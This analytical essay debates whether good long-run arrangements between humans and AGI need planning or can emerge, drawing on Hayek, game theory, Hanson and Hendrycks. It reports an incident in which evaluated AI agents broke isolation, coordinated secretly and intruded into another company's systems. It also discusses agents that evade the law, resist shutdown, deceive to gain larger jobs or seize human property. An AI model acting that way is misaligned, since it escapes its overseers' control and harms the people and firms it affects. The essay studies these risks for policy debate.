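# Planning and emergence in long-run arrangements between humans and AGI

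## What do planning and emergence mean, and what has to be arranged?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. If companies or governments build it, people and AI systems will have to live together on some terms for a long time, perhaps permanently. Those terms include who owns the systems, who may give them orders, and who puts things right when they do harm. Some people think someone has to work out good terms in advance and put them into force. Others expect good terms to emerge from trade, competition, habit and the correction of successive mistakes, roughly as languages and markets did. The argument is much older than computers, and much of its vocabulary comes from Scottish moral philosophy and Austrian economics.

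Suppose AI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal) do most of the work in a country, including running the ports, drafting contracts and assessing people's tax. The agents at a large port start turning away a small shipping line because its ships tend to arrive late, which costs the port money. The legislature may have decided years ago who can make them stop, through a statute that names the port as owner, lets a public inspector overrule the agents, and requires the supplier to retrain them within a month. Or there may be no such statute. In that case, the port bought its agents from the cheapest supplier, which kept the right to modify them under its standard contract. An insurer insisted on a log of everything they did, and a judge held, in a case about spoiled fruit, that a human manager had to answer complaints within a week. Together, these arrangements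 also determine who can make the agents stop, and the result might even be decent, but nobody chose it.

Either way the country has an arrangement, meaning a lasting pattern of behaviour, rules and power under which humans and AGI live together. Planning means choosing an arrangement in advance and acting to bring it about. Emergence means that an arrangement results from many separate actions, none of them aimed at producing it. (Machine-learning researchers use "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones.) The default outcome is what happens if no one makes a special, coordinated effort to change it. It can include a great deal of planning, as it did when the port, the supplier and the insurer each planned for itself.

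### Behaviour, compliance and institutions

People who call for a plan may mean different things. Some mean a plan for how AI systems behave. The usual term here is alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. A system can do what its users intend without doing what is good for people. For example, the port's agents may do exactly what the port's manager wants, and the shipping line may still go bankrupt for no good reason.

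Others worry more about whether the humans will comply. Compliance means keeping to a rule or promise, even when breaking it would be advantageous. A supplier that can modify every agent in the country's ports has presumably promised not to use that power to spy on the cargo. Well-behaved AI offers little protection if its owners or their governments break such promises, and an obedient system might make breaking them easier.

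Institutions are durable sets of formal rules or informal norms that shape what people or AI agents do. The port statute is one, and so is an unwritten custom among port managers of never sending agents into a rival's systems. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that any good future with AI depends on two kinds of institutions: conditions for coexistence in which humans keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture that keeps relations between rival powers stable enough for anyone to build those conditions. On that view, a national port statute might achieve nothing if the great powers are close to war.

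Success with single AI systems may also fail to carry over to large groups of them. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues this from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 AI agents isolated from each other during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions that nobody at OpenAI had written. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation worked. One episode in one company's tests is weak evidence about arrangements that last for decades, but it does show that rules can develop among AI agents, including in a bad direction.

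### Made orders and grown orders

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson made the classic statement that social rules often have no author. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his example, the man who first claimed a field and meant to leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson distrusted stories of great founders for the same reason. He thought Romulus and Lycurgus probably played a leading part among people who already leaned towards the institutions later credited to the two men. He even said that no government is copied from a plan, a claim that became harder to defend after the Philadelphia convention drew up a plan of government for the United States in 1787.

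Ferguson gave a harmful example of a result of human action that nobody designed. The man who first placed himself under a leader, he wrote, did not see that he was setting a precedent for permanent subordination, under which the greedy would seize his possessions and the arrogant would claim his service. Readers who like markets still tend to quote Ferguson as if he were praising whatever emerges without a plan.

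Two centuries later the economist Friedrich Hayek turned Ferguson's remark into a theory. By "order" Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), meant a state of affairs in which knowing some part of the whole lets us form mostly correct expectations about the rest. He then separated two sources of it, with a Greek word for each. A *taxis* is a made order: somebody puts the elements in their places, as a general draws up a line of battle. A *kosmos* is a grown or spontaneous order, which forms itself as the elements respond to their own surroundings according to rules. (Hayek keeps the word "arrangement" for made orders alone. In the sense defined above it covers both.)

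A made order serves its maker's purpose, but it can only be as complex as the maker can survey. A grown order can be more complex than that, but it has no purpose of its own, and people can influence only its general character. Hayek's example is a crystal. No chemist could build one by placing the atoms, but a chemist can set up the conditions under which the atoms form the lattice, without controlling the size or position of each crystal. Hayek favoured grown orders for large societies mainly because no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among their members.

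Hayek distinguished the origin of an order from the origin of its rules, and he allowed that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on rules that people made deliberately. For example, a legislature could write every rule under which AI agents trade without knowing which agents would end up running which ports. So whether anyone should design the rules is a separate question from whether anyone should design the result.

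Hayek also thought that only some rules would produce a society. If everyone followed the rule of killing or fleeing every stranger they met, behaviour would be perfectly regular, but there would be no society. Each person would gain by ignoring some of the rules that a good order needs, so somebody has to enforce them. In his essay *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981), Hayek points out that enforcement requires an organisation, which is a made order. Barry (1982), surveying the tradition, likewise notes that Hayek did not regard a *kosmos* as completely self-correcting.

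This concession opens Hayek to attack. *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (Cato Unbound, 2009) contains the objection that if all spontaneous orders include constructed parts, the difference between the two kinds depends on one's point of view, and Hayek has no ground for criticising constructed orders unless he believes that whatever evolves is good. The first point counts against classifying whole societies as either spontaneous or constructed. It is a weaker objection to asking whether somebody chose a particular rule to produce a particular result, which can usually be answered. The second point seems right, because the fact that a rule evolved is not by itself evidence that people should want to live under it.

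Management researchers reached a similar view by studying firms. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treated the deliberate and the emergent as two ends of a continuum. They placed eight types of real strategy along it, from "planned" at one end to types such as "consensus" and "imposed", which owe little to the prior intentions of the firm's leaders. The types in between are the interesting ones for AGI. Under an "umbrella" strategy, for instance, leaders set outer limits and let others choose within them. A law that forbade AI agents to own weapons and restricted nothing else would be an umbrella strategy.

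Another option is to wait and then act. Mintzberg, in *Need a strategy?*, compares strategies to plants that come up in a garden without being planted, and advises managers to pull up the destructive ones at once and build a hothouse around the promising ones. Much of the common law developed in roughly this way. But a gardener can see what is growing and already has the authority to pull it up. Whether humans will keep that authority with AGI is one of the things in dispute.

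### Four claims about planning

People arguing over whether AGI needs a plan often conflate four claims. The first is that planning is *necessary*, meaning that no good arrangement will come about without a plan. The second is that it is *sufficient*, meaning that a good plan, once people carry it out, will produce a good arrangement. The third is that it is *feasible*, meaning that people could draw up such a plan and carry it out. The fourth is that it is *legitimate*, meaning that the planners have the right to bind everyone who will live under the result. None of these claims follows from any other. People also hold them in weaker forms. For example, "necessary" often means only that a good arrangement is unlikely without a plan.

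| View | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Feasible? | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People must plan for AGI and will not manage it in time | Yes | Undecided | No | Undecided |
| A few AI companies could plan it well but have no right to | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Courts and markets would get there anyway, though a plan would do no harm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elected governments should write rules and expect to rewrite them | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

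Different combinations of these views lead to different conclusions about what to do. Someone who thinks planning is necessary but hopeless has a strong reason to oppose building AGI at all. Someone who doubts only its legitimacy will want different planners, but may find the plan itself acceptable.

Claims about what is necessary get the most attention. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* describes a handful of large companies racing to build AGI with little regulation or outside oversight, and he finds good reason for deep pessimism about the outcome. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue in *Planning and Preparedness* that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Both are judgements about a situation nobody has been in yet. *Governance by Design* (2026) is unusually open about how untested its own claim is. It derives sixteen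 institutions for societies of AI agents from the sociology of Talcott Parsons, then calls the claim that all sixteen are required "a design recommendation grounded in Parsonian theory, not an empirically validated law". It also says that a society of agents that stayed cooperative and aligned with fewer than eight of the sixteen in place would count against the claim.

Törnberg argues for design but is cautious about whether it would be sufficient. Principles that work among humans may fail among agents that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure, so he wants experiments that place matched populations of agents under different rules. He also makes legitimacy a condition, since the humans who direct AI agents must answer to the people their decisions affect. Whether planning is feasible depends largely on how much is planned. Hayek denied that any complex society had ever been fully planned,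 but his claim counts only against planning every detail and hardly at all against planning a few rules.

A dispute in late November 2026 shows how easily the claims are confused. Critics accused the AI company Anthropic of planning a handover, the transfer of final decisions about society from people to AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), answered that the company's plan did not amount to a plan. The critics' complaint is largely about legitimacy and would stand even if the handover went smoothly, whereas Mowshowitz's is that something necessary is missing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the accusations at length, but answering one complaint does not necessarily answer the other.

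### Rules that hold and rules that do not

People may not keep a rule even when it is a good one and the planners have every right to propose it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of this problem called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, agree to hold back each new model for three months of safety testing. Each then decides privately whether to keep the rule or break it. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second, and higher is better.

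| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. So A does better by breaking the rule whatever B does, and since the game is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both developers therefore break the rule and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each, and this can happen without either being stupid or malicious.

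An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Here mutual breaking is the only one. A self-enforcing arrangement is one that each party does best to keep while the others keep it, and the testing rule fails this test because 5 is more than 3. A fine would repair it. Any fine above 2 brings the reward for breaking the rule against an honest partner below 3, and then keeping the rule is the better choice in every case. But someone has to detect the breach and collect the fine, which brings back Hayek's point about enforcement. (Repeated dealings between the same parties can also change the sums.)

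Some rules need no such help. Once most drivers keep to the left, a driver who keeps to the right is mainly a danger to himself, so the custom needs hardly any policing, whether a parliament chose it or it emerged on its own. But a self-enforcing arrangement can still be a bad one. Mutual breaking in the table is just as stable as the rule of the road, and both developers would be glad to be rid of it.

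Whether real AI developers face these payoffs is an empirical question. If the 5 were a 2, perhaps because releasing an untested model would badly damage the firm, both developers keeping the rule would be an equilibrium. Both breaking it would also be an equilibrium, since 1 still beats 0, so each developer's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do. Planners might then only have to make a promise believable, whereas with the original 5 they have to change the payoffs.

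How soon anyone would have to do this for AGI was uncertain in autumn 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on 20 November that models kept improving at tasks a computer can check, but its staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A METR study from earlier that month, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. But Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark charts imply.

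## Why might a good outcome come about without a plan?

The best case for leaving AGI unplanned relies on mechanisms rather than luck. Prices, demanding customers, existing law and people's slowness to change how they work already push scattered decisions in useful directions, and they might do the same for AGI. Each mechanism depends on different conditions, so someone can reasonably trust one and think another hopeless.

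### Knowledge that no planner has

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no economic planner ever has all the knowledge needed to find the best use of resources. Knowledge of resources, preferences and techniques exists in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces, and much of it concerns particular times and places. If one mind had all of it, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. One of Hayek's examples is the shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half empty. A ministry would struggle to do this job, because the ship would probably have left by the time the ministry heard about the empty hold. Statistics don't help much either, because officials produce them by lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be important for a particular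 decision.

Prices can coordinate people who don't know why conditions have changed. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. Its price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the users of those economise too. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order. Hayek did not think these adjustments were perfect, and he rejected the idea that the best possible system had grown up by some miracle. He thought people stumbled on prices and then built the modern division of labour around them.

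Somebody will have to decide which jobs to give to AI agents and how closely to watch them. A national plan might require a human to approve every change to a ship's berth. This would do little harm at a port that handles coal, but at one that handles fresh fruit, the cargo would rot while the agents waited for approval. Hayek would leave the decision to each port's managers, because they know what kind of port they run and the cost of spoiled fruit gives them a reason to act on that knowledge.

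Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts may command the best *scientific* knowledge. Knowing how to test whether a model will deceive its operators looks more like scientific knowledge than knowing which ship has room this week. So his argument is strong against planning who uses AI for what, but fairly weak against a shared safety test.

It also fails where a harm has no price. Suppose the port's agents save money by keeping ships waiting offshore with their engines running, and the smoke drifts over a town. The port pays nothing for the smoke, so its managers have no financial reason to stop. A follower of Hayek can reply that a planner doesn't know what the smoke costs either, and that the better remedy is to let the townspeople sue, which puts a price on it. This reply is good for smoke but weaker for a small chance of a disaster, because a company can't pay out more than it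 has. Hayek's economy also keeps going because another supplier steps in when one fails to deliver, and a sufficiently bad failure might leave no other supplier.

### Customers who want AI that does as it is told

Hardly anyone would pay for AI agents that ignored instructions, so developers have a commercial reason to make them obedient, whatever they think about the future of humanity. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation, concedes some truth to the view that competition will naturally reward safety and so make government intervention unnecessary or even harmful.

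Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a detailed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably, so a system with no common sense would fail long before it could do much damage. They also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth buying, and people to spend a growing share of their work telling AI systems what to do and checking that they have done it.

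Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit known for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these differences in success. That seems plausible, but they compare only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, had also been aggressive and was still in business. Also, regulators took away Cruise's licence, not disappointed passengers.

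Customers can discipline developers only if they notice failures, trace them to the product and can go elsewhere. Even expert customers may not notice. Epic, a health-records company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate when the company validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help when the doctor has not yet recognized the sepsis.

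Other failures are hidden from customers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty to report serious AI incidents has important gaps. It gives two examples of incidents that came to light late: a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Customers can't leave a company over an incident they haven't heard of, and they may be unable to leave even if they have. In July 2026 Narayanan and Akash Kapur warned that AI companies' efforts to stop being interchangeable could trap their business customers, according to the list of essays in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*.

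A capable system might also behave well in small jobs to get bigger ones. This would undermine the paperclip argument, which relies on bad systems failing early. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and keep further defences in place in case they miss it. Whether that works depends on how models behave in practice, which the section after next discusses. But this protection comes from developers and testers, and customers contribute little to it.

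Even a perfectly obedient product may be bad for everyone except its buyer. For example, a fraudster may ask a model for a persuasive email, and the model often can't distinguish this from a request for marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences against misuse outside the model, in things like email filters and safer browsers. They also say that races to cut corners on safety have been extremely common, including in steamboats, meatpacking and mining, but that such a race stops once inspections, liability or labelling make companies bear the costs of their own carelessness. This may well be right, but it relies heavily on government.

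### Sharing a law instead of sharing values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems will want. In his blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), he described asking his students what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easily killed. A workshop of AI experts had been more generous, but mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point.

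Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for people they liked, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, and would hardly bother to survey the inhabitants' values. He argued that while robots are about as capable as humans, humans should want capable, law-abiding trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, he thought, humans will be more like people choosing a country to retire to. They will have few skills to sell but will still own property, so they will need neighbours who respect it. In a rich enough world, even a small share of the property would pay for a comfortable life.

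It is not obvious why such powerful neighbours would respect it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson, sets out when they apparently would not. Let *V* be what the property is worth to the AI, *C* the cost of taking it, and *H* the value of whatever the human would have produced with it. Taking the property pays if

*V* − *C* > *H*.

For example, if a plot of land is worth 100 to an AI system, costs 20 to seize and would yield 5 if left with its owner, the system gains more by seizing it, 80 rather than 5. Hanson's answer depends on a condition in his post, that robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans. If the AI systems hold their data centres under the same kind of title deed as the human holds the land, a seizure that cast doubt on every deed might cost them 500, far more than the 80 gained. The person who replied had thought that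 law would protect people only while AI was about as intellectually weak as they are, but moved somewhat towards Hanson's view.

However, all the AI systems share the loss of 500, while the thief alone gets the 80. The others would have to punish the thief, and they would have less reason to do so if they could agree to treat property deeds held by humans as a separate category. European settlers in North America respected each other's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there.

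A bigger problem is that AI systems might come to write the law. Suppose a legislature that relies on AI for its drafting passes a statute under which land counts as abandoned if its owner fails to answer a notice within one second. The statute applies equally to everyone, but humans could lose all their land even if every AI system obeyed it. Hanson saw a version of this danger, noting that immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper. If robots could vote at all, he said, he would prefer that they vote like most voters. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* proposes a stricter division, in which only humans make laws and draft contracts, and AI systems learn to interpret them. That would guard against the one-second statute if somebody still enforced the division after AI had become much better than humans at drafting.

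Readers of Hanson's post raised two further objections. One said that if we can build robots to value obeying the law, we can presumably give them other values too, and have no reason not to. I don't think Hanson's argument rules this out, except where the robots obey only out of self-interest. Another reader feared that a single system would seize power, but thought a shared law might work if many AI systems competed with each other.

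Hanson never recommended just waiting. He ended by saying that good law is what "we should most strive to create and preserve". According to the blog Bayesian Investor, he has since proposed liability rules for AGI that becomes powerful very quickly. The blogger at first thought the proposal was close to a total ban on AGI, but came to prefer it to a pause and suggested that the most ambitious AI companies carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

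### Change that takes decades

All of these mechanisms need time, because customers have to find out what they have bought and courts have to hear cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that there will be plenty of time, because AI is a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they insist that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They separate three kinds of progress that people often confuse.

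| Stage | What changes | Example at a port | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Models become more capable | A model learns to schedule ships in a simulation | Computing costs, researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Applications | Developers turn models into products | A supplier sells a berth-planning system | Real mistakes are expensive, so learning from them is slow |
| Adoption | People and organisations change how they work | The port rewrites its contracts and retrains its staff | Habit, training, safety rules and law |

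On their view, methods can improve suddenly without the economy changing suddenly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars crash freely as they learned. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

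Narayanan and Kapoor therefore forecast change over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it, through measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences for important systems. They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict powerful AI to a few actors. They argue that the techniques are already widely known and that depending on a few companies' models creates single points of failure. They acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging openly available models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they ask policymakers to be ready to change course. Their analysis also has a large gap because it excludes military AI.

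Economic figures from 2026 mostly fit the view that AI will change society gradually. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson disputes what proponents of this view say about the risks but accepts what they say about the labour market, noting average GDP growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that looked vulnerable. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reports a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which only 37% said that AI contributed to their operating profits. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), finds people adopting generative AI so normally that it is boring. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen expects human bottlenecks to limit the rise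 in annual growth, from 2% to only about 2.5%. At the higher rate, an economy doubles in about 28 years instead of 35.

None of these figures measures how much control people have handed over. A port that let AI agents make all its decisions but earned no more than before would appear in the survey as a slow adopter.

METR estimates that capabilities have been improving at about double their earlier pace. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that this concerns methods and does not refute a claim about adoption, but that makes their thesis rather hard to disprove. They say the evidence that would count against it is rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes matter.

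Also, some dangers don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face's systems without any customer first changing its habits. This counts against the original essay's claim that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it.

Two months before that incident, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) had acknowledged a related gap, which is that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption. The paper did not expect the transition to be smooth by default, but it still opposed drastic restrictions. Restrictions gain little time because rivals can match the leading models within months, and defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Software that finds security flaws faster than any human has been freely available for years, and it became a standard part of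 defence.

In his July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct and useful unless and until there is some discontinuity. His summary of the talk gives recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as an example, though he said he was not losing sleep over it. In May he had called the possibility that AI will automate most cognitive labour "worth taking seriously", in the abstract for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026). An August essay by him and Kapoor concluded that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, based on what its subtitle calls early evidence from two case studies. Two cases aren't enough to show how long that will remain true. AI research is also probably where adoption could be fastest, since a developer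 using its own models doesn't need a hospital's approval or have to persuade sceptical customers.

### The plans already in place

People who argue against planning for AGI usually oppose only new plans and take a great deal of older planning for granted. Buyers can respond to the price of tin only if somebody owns the tin and contracts to deliver it are enforced. Hanson's retirees need title deeds and a court that will uphold them. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation" in AI, but according to *Radical Optionality*, he would still have government enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through voluntary standards.

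Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that unplanned developments can depend on planned rules. They expect slow adoption in medicine partly because the American drug regulator supervises medical devices, and they credit regulators' power to revoke licences with restraining self-driving car companies. They also give examples of rules that helped businesses nobody had planned to grow. In 2000 a federal law made electronic signatures valid in the United States, which helped people to trust online trade. In 2016 the American aviation regulator set clear rules for small drones, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

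The case for emergence depends on old institutions still working when AI agents do most of the work, and some may not. Revoking Cruise's licence was easy in one respect, because the cities where it operated could manage without it. Revoking the licence of a company whose agents run every port in the country would be much harder, and the company would know it. A court that takes two years over a case about spoiled fruit may be fast enough for human traders but too slow for agents that rewrite their contracts every hour.

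Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that making schools, hospitals and power grids more resilient is "not automatic" and requires investment and planning. Legislators have to fund the work, and many agencies have to cooperate, which the two say the US federal government is not known for doing well. They blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. Unless governments get better at this ordinary work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be forced into the drastic measures that the pair oppose.

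## Why might unplanned competition leave people worse off?

Competition spreads whatever grows fastest, and that has mostly served people because growing businesses and states needed so many of them. People who would leave AGI to markets expect competition to reward the AI systems that serve people best, but several writers fear that AGI would end businesses' and states' need for people while the competition continued.

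Farming may be a precedent. Many archaeologists think early farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them. But a field feeds far more people than the same area of forest, so farmers multiplied and took over most of the good land. This could have happened even if hardly anyone preferred the farmer's life.

### Selection without biology

Selection pressure is the tendency of competition to spread whatever grows fastest, whether or not anyone wants it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to the far future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined artificial minds that can copy themselves. Some spend part of their time on things people value, such as play and friendship, while others spend all of it earning resources and making copies. If play no longer helps minds earn resources, those that have dropped it will eventually outnumber the rest. Bostrom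 thought even consciousness might disappear this way, leaving an advanced civilisation with nobody to enjoy it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects something similar much sooner. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and web browsers meet all three. Internet Explorer died out, while Chrome spread so widely that Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology.

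Competition between ports would probably push their AI agents toward breaking the law. Suppose one port tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The second port's agents can do everything the first port's agents can, plus some profitable things that the first port forbids. The second port therefore tends to earn more, and other ports copy its instructions. Lawbreaking spreads, although perhaps no manager wanted more of it. Developers racing each other are under similar pressure.

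Hendrycks points to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar means an average, then

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term measures selection, and it is negative when individuals with more of the trait leave fewer copies. The second measures how far copies differ from their originals. Suppose half of all port agents are strict about the law (*z* = 1) and half are lax (*z* = 0). In each round a strict agent leaves 1 copy on average and a lax agent leaves 1.2. The first term is then −0.05/1.1, or about −0.045, so the strict share falls from 50% to about 45% in one round. After ten rounds it is about 14%.

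Suppose suppliers retrain one in twelve of the lax copies to be strict. The second term becomes +0.045, which cancels the first, and the strict share stays at half. So people can hold back selection of this strength with fairly modest effort, but they have to repeat the retraining in every round. Each port with lax agents also makes more money by avoiding it.

Hendrycks calls the traits that would spread "selfish", meaning only that they help an agent propagate at others' expense. Managers will keep an agent that looks useful, even if it isn't. They will also hesitate to remove one if work would stop without it, so agents that are hard to switch off will tend to last longer. Biological evolution usually takes hundreds or thousands of years to change a population noticeably, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could pass within minutes.

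His historical evidence is weaker. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The more capable systems that replaced it learn for themselves, in ways that their developers don't fully understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that AI has been getting more selfish.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks for relying on verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics could have supplied a formal model. The criticism is fair. The Price equation gives the direction of change only if we already know which traits help agents spread. If customers punished lawbreaking severely enough, for example, agents that strictly obey the law would be the ones to spread.

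The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find Hendrycks's argument "not compelling as it stands", because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in a forum post also titled *The Selfish Machine*, goes further and says that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

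LeCun's remark is about the past, though, and Hendrycks worries about what happens once many agents compete. A better reason for hope is that people select the AI agents, much as breeders have long selected dogs, and most dogs like people. But people may no longer do the selecting if AI agents come to choose the port's suppliers and train their own successors.

### Why the economy, culture and the state need people

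People could lose their influence even if selfish agents never spread and every AI system did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen slowly as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. The paper argues that all three serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and because they depend on human work and thought, so they tend to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

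Farmers, sailors and baristas work to supply a customer's coffee mostly because she can pay, and she can pay mostly because somebody needs her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that pay would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale.

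Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, but AGI could do those as well. Firms that kept close human oversight would lose ground to firms that gave it up. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would leave employers little choice but to use AI. In one scenario that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists' simulations, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The healthy employment figures of 2026 are therefore compatible with both their account and a much better outcome.

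Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and habits that compete for human hosts. Harmful ideas have often spread, but a community that adopted a sufficiently ruinous one tended to fail, and the idea died out with it. Machines that write, recommend and pass on ideas could remove this limit. The best example so far is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and the coverage entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and users and journalists did much of the spreading, so Sydney shows only that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

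States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can afford to ignore their citizens. The comparison is useful, but Norway was a democracy long before it found a great deal of oil, and it still is one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong may survive the loss of the state's need for its citizens, even though that need helped to create them.

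These losses could reinforce each other. Firms with economic power can use it to influence law and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and the new laws can then bring them more money. Efforts to reduce one loss may also worsen another. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs and the government responds by taxing AI firms and paying every citizen an income. Nobody starves, but the government no longer needs the citizens' taxes, and the citizens can't live without its payments, so they have much less power to bargain with it.

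Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while losing their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI firms outbid people for land and energy, even in a booming economy and without anyone wishing people harm.

Voters and governments have often corrected markets before, for example by banning child labour. Kulveit and colleagues would say that those governments still needed their people. That need can't be the full explanation, because many countries have also passed laws against cruelty to animals, which can neither strike nor vote. But those same countries keep enormous numbers of chickens in factory farms.

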